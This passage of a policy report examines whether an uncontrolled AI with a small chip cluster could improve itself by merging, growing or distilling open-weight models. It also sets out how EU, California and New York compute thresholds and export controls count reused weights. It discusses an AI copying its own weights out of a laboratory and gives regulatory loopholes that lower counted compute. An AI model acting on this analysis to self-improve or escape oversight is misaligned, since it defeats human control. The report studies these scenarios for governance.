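But *R* also depends on what fraction of each improvement reaches the successor. Suppose *R* is 1.5 when every generation is trained from scratch, and that merging or editing carries over only half of the improvements. Then *R* drops to 0.75 and the process dies out, however short the cycle. An AI that skips retraining therefore has to gain more from the shorter cycle than it loses from the improvements it can't transfer to existing weights.

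### How strong the loop is now

Economists have tried to estimate whether such a loop already sustains itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition with three factors:

$$\text{return to research}\times\text{research gained from capability}\times\text{capability gained from efficiency}>1$$

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The condition then holds if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

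They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points over the preceding period, which works out at 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then a little under 0.6, so on these numbers the loop isn't self-sustaining.

The 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is self-reported, and it comes from a survey about one model, while the 16 points are for another. But it is also an average over more than a year, and they expect that a point adds more to research now than it did at the start. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

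Reusing weights would do little to this condition. A 40% saving on a training run counts as making training 1.67 times as efficient, which is worth about 3.3 points on the index. But the AI gets that gain once, and the three factors stay the same. The saving also applies to a small part of the bill. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. Cutting the final runs by 40% would save 4% of the total. (Some experiments are themselves training runs, so growth might shorten those as well.)

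An AI with few chips may also gain less from better algorithms. Work by Gundlach and others suggests that better algorithms have improved pretraining by about 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. Under this formula, if compute is fixed, better algorithms stop helping once their quality exceeds the amount of compute.

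They also give the best reply, which is that laboratories may have found algorithms that work at large scale because that is what they were looking for. An AI limited to small training runs would have strong reason to look for methods that work better with little compute, and it might find some.

A recent METR experiment gives some idea of how well AI agents do at that. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and The Decoder reports that 82 improvements have made the run 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, then stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' labour cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up,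 though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The speedrun is the sort of training run that 64 chips could repeat thousands of times, so the result is discouraging for an AI trying to make up for a lack of compute with better ideas. But this was only one task, and the agents started from a point where people had already found the easier gains.

### Starting from other people's models

The AI can't pretrain anything like V4, so its successors can only be as good as the best model it can download, plus whatever reuse adds. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. The lag is longer for some abilities, at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs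 of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, the 8-point gap corresponds to about 3.4 times as much compute. To overtake the closed models, an AI starting from the best open-weight model would need a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3.4 across the whole index. Prompting, tools and fine-tuning reach that on some tests, but the closed models already use them. Among the reuse methods, merging nine specialists comes closest, with a gain of about 2.9, but that was measured on a few subjects and against an average specialist.

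Smaller gains go out of date quickly. If 8 points are worth four months, then the 3.3 points from a 40% training saving are worth about seven weeks, even if the AI could apply that saving to a model as large as V4. Gains from merging can also go out of date quickly, as TNG found when DeepSeek updated R1 shortly before the Chimera results came out.

Open-weight models are also getting harder to run. The investor Tunguz notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026, and that Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion the same week. Kimi K3's weights alone fill 35 of the 64 chips at one byte each, and don't fit at two bytes each. An AI with a fixed number of chips may therefore have to use smaller open-weight models, which are further behind.

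Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers has the same limit. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a model with 13 billion weights that learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. The fine-tuning would take the 64 chips about a day. As they point out, the method can't improve the largest models because it needs a better model as the teacher. An AI could use this approach, or merge good open-weight models, to get close to the leading models with very little compute, but that wouldn't show whether it could surpass them.

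## How limits on compute count reused weights

Laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute to decide which models they cover, but reusing weights makes training compute hard to define. Merging two versions of DeepSeek's larger V4 model takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, while pretraining V4 took 9.7 × 10²⁴. If only the merge counts, no compute threshold would cover a merged model, but if the parent models' training also counts, a merge of V4 models is almost exactly at the European Union's main threshold.

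### Why laws use training compute

Lawmakers want to sort models before anyone knows what they can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act, use training compute for this. The main reasons are that it reflects both the size of a model and the amount of its training data, and that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It works as a proxy because more training usually makes a better model, so it fails if someone can improve a model without training it.

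The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶, as did President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor's administration rescinded (DLA Piper, 2025). The table shows how the current rules treat each kind of reuse.

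| | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Merged model | Parents' training counts | Unclear, no mention of merging |
| Grown model | Small model's training counts | Small model's training probably counts |
| Model trained on another's answers | Teacher's training doesn't count | No mention (New York dropped its rule in 2026) |
| Outsider who alters a downloaded model | Responsible if the change took over a third of the original compute | Responsible only for using over 10²⁶ FLOP itself |

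### The European Union counts the parents

Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer merges or averages weights, or starts training from existing ones, the compute that trained those weights counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. This covers growth, because a grown model starts from a smaller model's weights. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 6 × 10²⁴ to enlarge it, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold. The Commission wrote this rule for the systemic-risk test. For the lower threshold of 10²³, used to decide whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only compute that directly updates the model's weights, so the treatment of a merge of small models is less clear.

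Models that merge well share a pretraining run, and the guidelines leave open whether that run counts once or once per parent. Counting it twice would put a merge of two V4 models at 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although nobody did that much computing. Counting it once seems more sensible, and gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP plus the parents' fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worth about 3% of pretraining would take that total over the threshold, but the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so V4 could fall on either side in any case. If the run counts once, a merged model's total is barely higher than one parent's, and whether it crosses the threshold depends mainly on whether the base model was already close.

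The compute used to search for a merge recipe probably also counts. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, and testing 1,000 recipes to keep one is similar. Counting the search makes no practical difference, since the search for a merge of 7-billion-weight models took less than a millionth of the threshold.

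When a new model is trained by distillation, meaning it learns from the answers or predictions of an existing model, the compute used to train the existing model need not count. A developer can therefore pass on much the same abilities by distillation or by copying weights, but the original models' compute counts only if it copies weights. DeepSeek combined V4's specialist models by training a single model to match their predictions, so the compute for fine-tuning the specialists need not count. It would count if DeepSeek had merged the specialists' weights instead.

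Who is responsible for the altered model is a separate question. When the original developer merges its own checkpoints, the Commission treats the result as a later stage of the same model. An outsider becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

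Someone who downloads a model and doubles its size would normally pass that threshold, because the training takes 2.4 times the original compute even with a 40% saving. Heavily trained models are an exception. Samragh and colleagues at Apple nearly tripled the size of a small model using about 31% of its original training compute. Their models were far too small for the systemic-risk rules to apply, but at a larger scale, someone who achieved the same growth with the same share of compute would have no new duties.

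Whether an outsider who merges models takes on a provider's duties depends on which compute counts as part of the change. TNG used a negligible amount to merge the weights into Chimera, which suggests that it has no such duties. R1's training could also count, since Chimera took R1's weights, but that probably wouldn't change the result. R1 and the other parent share their pretraining, and R1's further training probably took well under a third as much compute as that pretraining.

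The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk because of its abilities or impact, whatever its compute, which is how the Act can cover a merged model that turns out to be unexpectedly strong.

### California and New York count the developer's own compute

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) adds the compute for a model's first training run to the compute for the developer's later changes, including fine-tuning and any "other material modifications" to an earlier model. This wording fits growth fairly well but fits merging badly, because a merged model can have several original training runs and the law refers to one.

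The definition of a "frontier developer" matters more, because it covers only someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model. Someone who downloads two frontier models and merges them uses almost no FLOP. On a plain reading, the merged model could therefore be a frontier model without anyone being responsible for it as a frontier developer. A laboratory that merges its own frontier models, however, must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version.

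For now this gap is mostly theoretical, because V4's pretraining used about a tenth of the threshold. But the legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, could pose catastrophic risks in future and might need further legislation. The law also requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which models the definitions cover.

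New York at first went further. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model with more than $5 million of compute, regardless of the number of FLOP, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version dropped both this rule and a requirement that a frontier model's compute cost over $100 million. The definition in the New York State Senate's text is now almost word for word California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

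### Lower thresholds for cheaper methods

Growing a model can keep a developer under the EU threshold even if the parents' compute is counted in full. Suppose a model would take 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from random weights, and growth saves 35%, as it did for Du and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model. The developer then uses 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, including the small model's training, and gets an equally good model.

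Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose lowering the threshold for developers who use such methods. They examine growth, fine-tuning, distillation and related methods, and extra compute used when a model answers, but not merging. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines and SB 53, and their American examples are the rescinded executive order and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, but the thresholds they discuss are still in use.

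For growth, they collect published compute savings of 20% to 76% and suggest thresholds of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10²⁴ in the EU. More cautious thresholds would be 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁴. The 76% comes from an image classifier, and the same method saved 39% on one small language model and 60% on another. Du and colleagues' 35% would justify lowering the US threshold only to 6.5 × 10²⁵. The saving also shrinks as training goes on, so a threshold based on the best published figure would cover many models weaker than the ones lawmakers had in mind.

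Their rule for fine-tuning is to count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They reason that a model's loss varies by about 1% by chance, so a drop of 2% is the smallest that clearly indicates improvement. In Hoffmann and colleagues' results, loss falls roughly as compute to the power of 0.15, which gives

$$0.98^{-1/0.15}\approx1.144,$$

or about 14% more compute, which they round up. By the same formula, the Commission's one-third mark corresponds to a drop of about 4%. Both figures assume that the extra training is as general as pretraining, and most fine-tuning is much narrower.

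For distillation, they propose either covering any model whose teacher exceeded the compute threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher, or cutting the thresholds tenfold. Lawmakers in Brussels and New York have since taken the opposite approach.

Of the loopholes, using extra compute to answer requests is the closest to random search. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Voting among 50 noisy copies of a model does this on a smaller scale, and none of the three laws counts the extra compute. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting an equivalent amount toward the model's training compute. They acknowledge that regulators would struggle to monitor this, and that developers may avoid the method because it makes every request more expensive.

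These discounts would be hard to extend to merging because it has no stable compute saving. The estimated gain depends heavily on whether the merged model is compared with its average parent or its best one. An early draft of the vetoed Californian bill avoided this problem by covering any model reasonably expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. That would have covered a strong merged model, but developers would have had to predict a model's test scores to know whether the law applied to them.

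### Laws bind companies and chips bind everyone

All these thresholds rely on a person or company to estimate its compute and report it. The EU's duties also apply only to models on the EU market, including those that companies use internally for their products. An AI system outside anyone's control would not file a notification or follow the rule on how to count a merge. The law could still apply to people around it. For example, California requires frontier developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury.

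A shortage of chips limits such an AI whether or not it obeys any law. The 64 chips in the earlier example could run V4 on the first day, but they would need more than 12 years to perform the 10²⁵ FLOP of the lower threshold and about 126 years for the 10²⁶ FLOP of the higher one.

Export controls are laws that bind sellers and physically limit the chips buyers can get. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an American rule, effective on 19 November 2026, that requires a licence to ship advanced chips to data centres that provide a large amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The cutoff is 12 million units of total processing performance, the rule's measure of chip capacity. The rule is meant for foreign companies, and a cluster of 64 chips would fall far below the cutoff. It also removes an earlier control on exporting the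 weights of the most advanced models, which was part of a regulation the government had already said it would not enforce, so American export policy now concentrates on chips.

### Whether cheap reuse weakens chip limits

Reusing weights could weaken chip limits, which restrict new training, because the weights already hold the results of past training. Someone with 64 chips who downloads V4 gets the result of far more training than those chips could do. If merging, adding noise or editing could then improve the model within hours, and each round could start from the previous result, the model's abilities would no longer depend much on how many chips its owner had.

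That conclusion depends on gains that hold up on fresh tests across many tasks and accumulate from round to round. Experiments so far have found mostly small or narrow gains, and none has shown gains accumulating without further training. A weaker version of the argument requires only a steady supply of strong open-weight models, and it is already well supported because the best ones are only months behind closed models. In that version, though, nearly all the benefit comes from other people training models and choosing to publish them, and the reuse methods add little.

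The argument that reusing weights doesn't undermine limits on compute assumes that reuse saves a fixed percentage. If it cuts the compute needed for training by 40%, 64 chips are as useful as 107, and a regulator who knew about the saving could cancel it by allowing 38 chips instead of 64. Each doubling of the model still takes more compute than the last, and chips also limit how large a model the owner can run and how many questions it can answer.

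This argument holds only if growth keeps saving well under 75% per doubling, and merged or noisy models stay close to what their parents could do. Most experiments so far are consistent with this, but they mainly used models with fewer than 100 billion weights, and hardly anyone has tried many rounds. They therefore support the argument better for one step of reuse than for twenty.

### Open weights and research on efficiency

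A limit on chips alone misses the main resource of an AI that has few chips and depends mostly on published weights. In a 2023 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until it is safe, went much further in 2025. It proposed an international agreement that would cap training runs, track chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. That ban would presumably cover much research on training with less compute.

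Governments have mostly declined to restrict open weights. A US Commerce Department agency concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't justify restrictions and recommended monitoring instead. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models from American companies. The administration had not published the review's framework by mid-October, and it remains unclear which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The EU exempts freely licensed open models from some paperwork because they help research and innovation, unless the models pose systemic risk.

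Restricting releases of open weights would affect only future releases, since nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded. It would need Chinese developers to take part, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish some of the strongest open models. It would also do nothing about an AI that copied its own weights out of a laboratory. Protecting unreleased weights from theft, which both the EU and California already address, is more relevant to that case. A ban would also stop researchers from testing claims about new models by running the weights themselves. Dufour and colleagues could show that voting explained most of the gains from random noise only because they could run the same models.

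A ban on efficiency research would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Goddard and colleagues' tool can merge large models on a laptop, so inspectors watching data centres would miss this work. Growth experiments are easier to spot because they need long training runs, but they look much like any other training. A ban would make most sense if a small improvement in methods could set off rapid progress on a fixed number of chips. If growth never saves more than a third of the compute, stopping the research would achieve about as much as removing a third of the chips, but do much more harm to ordinary science.
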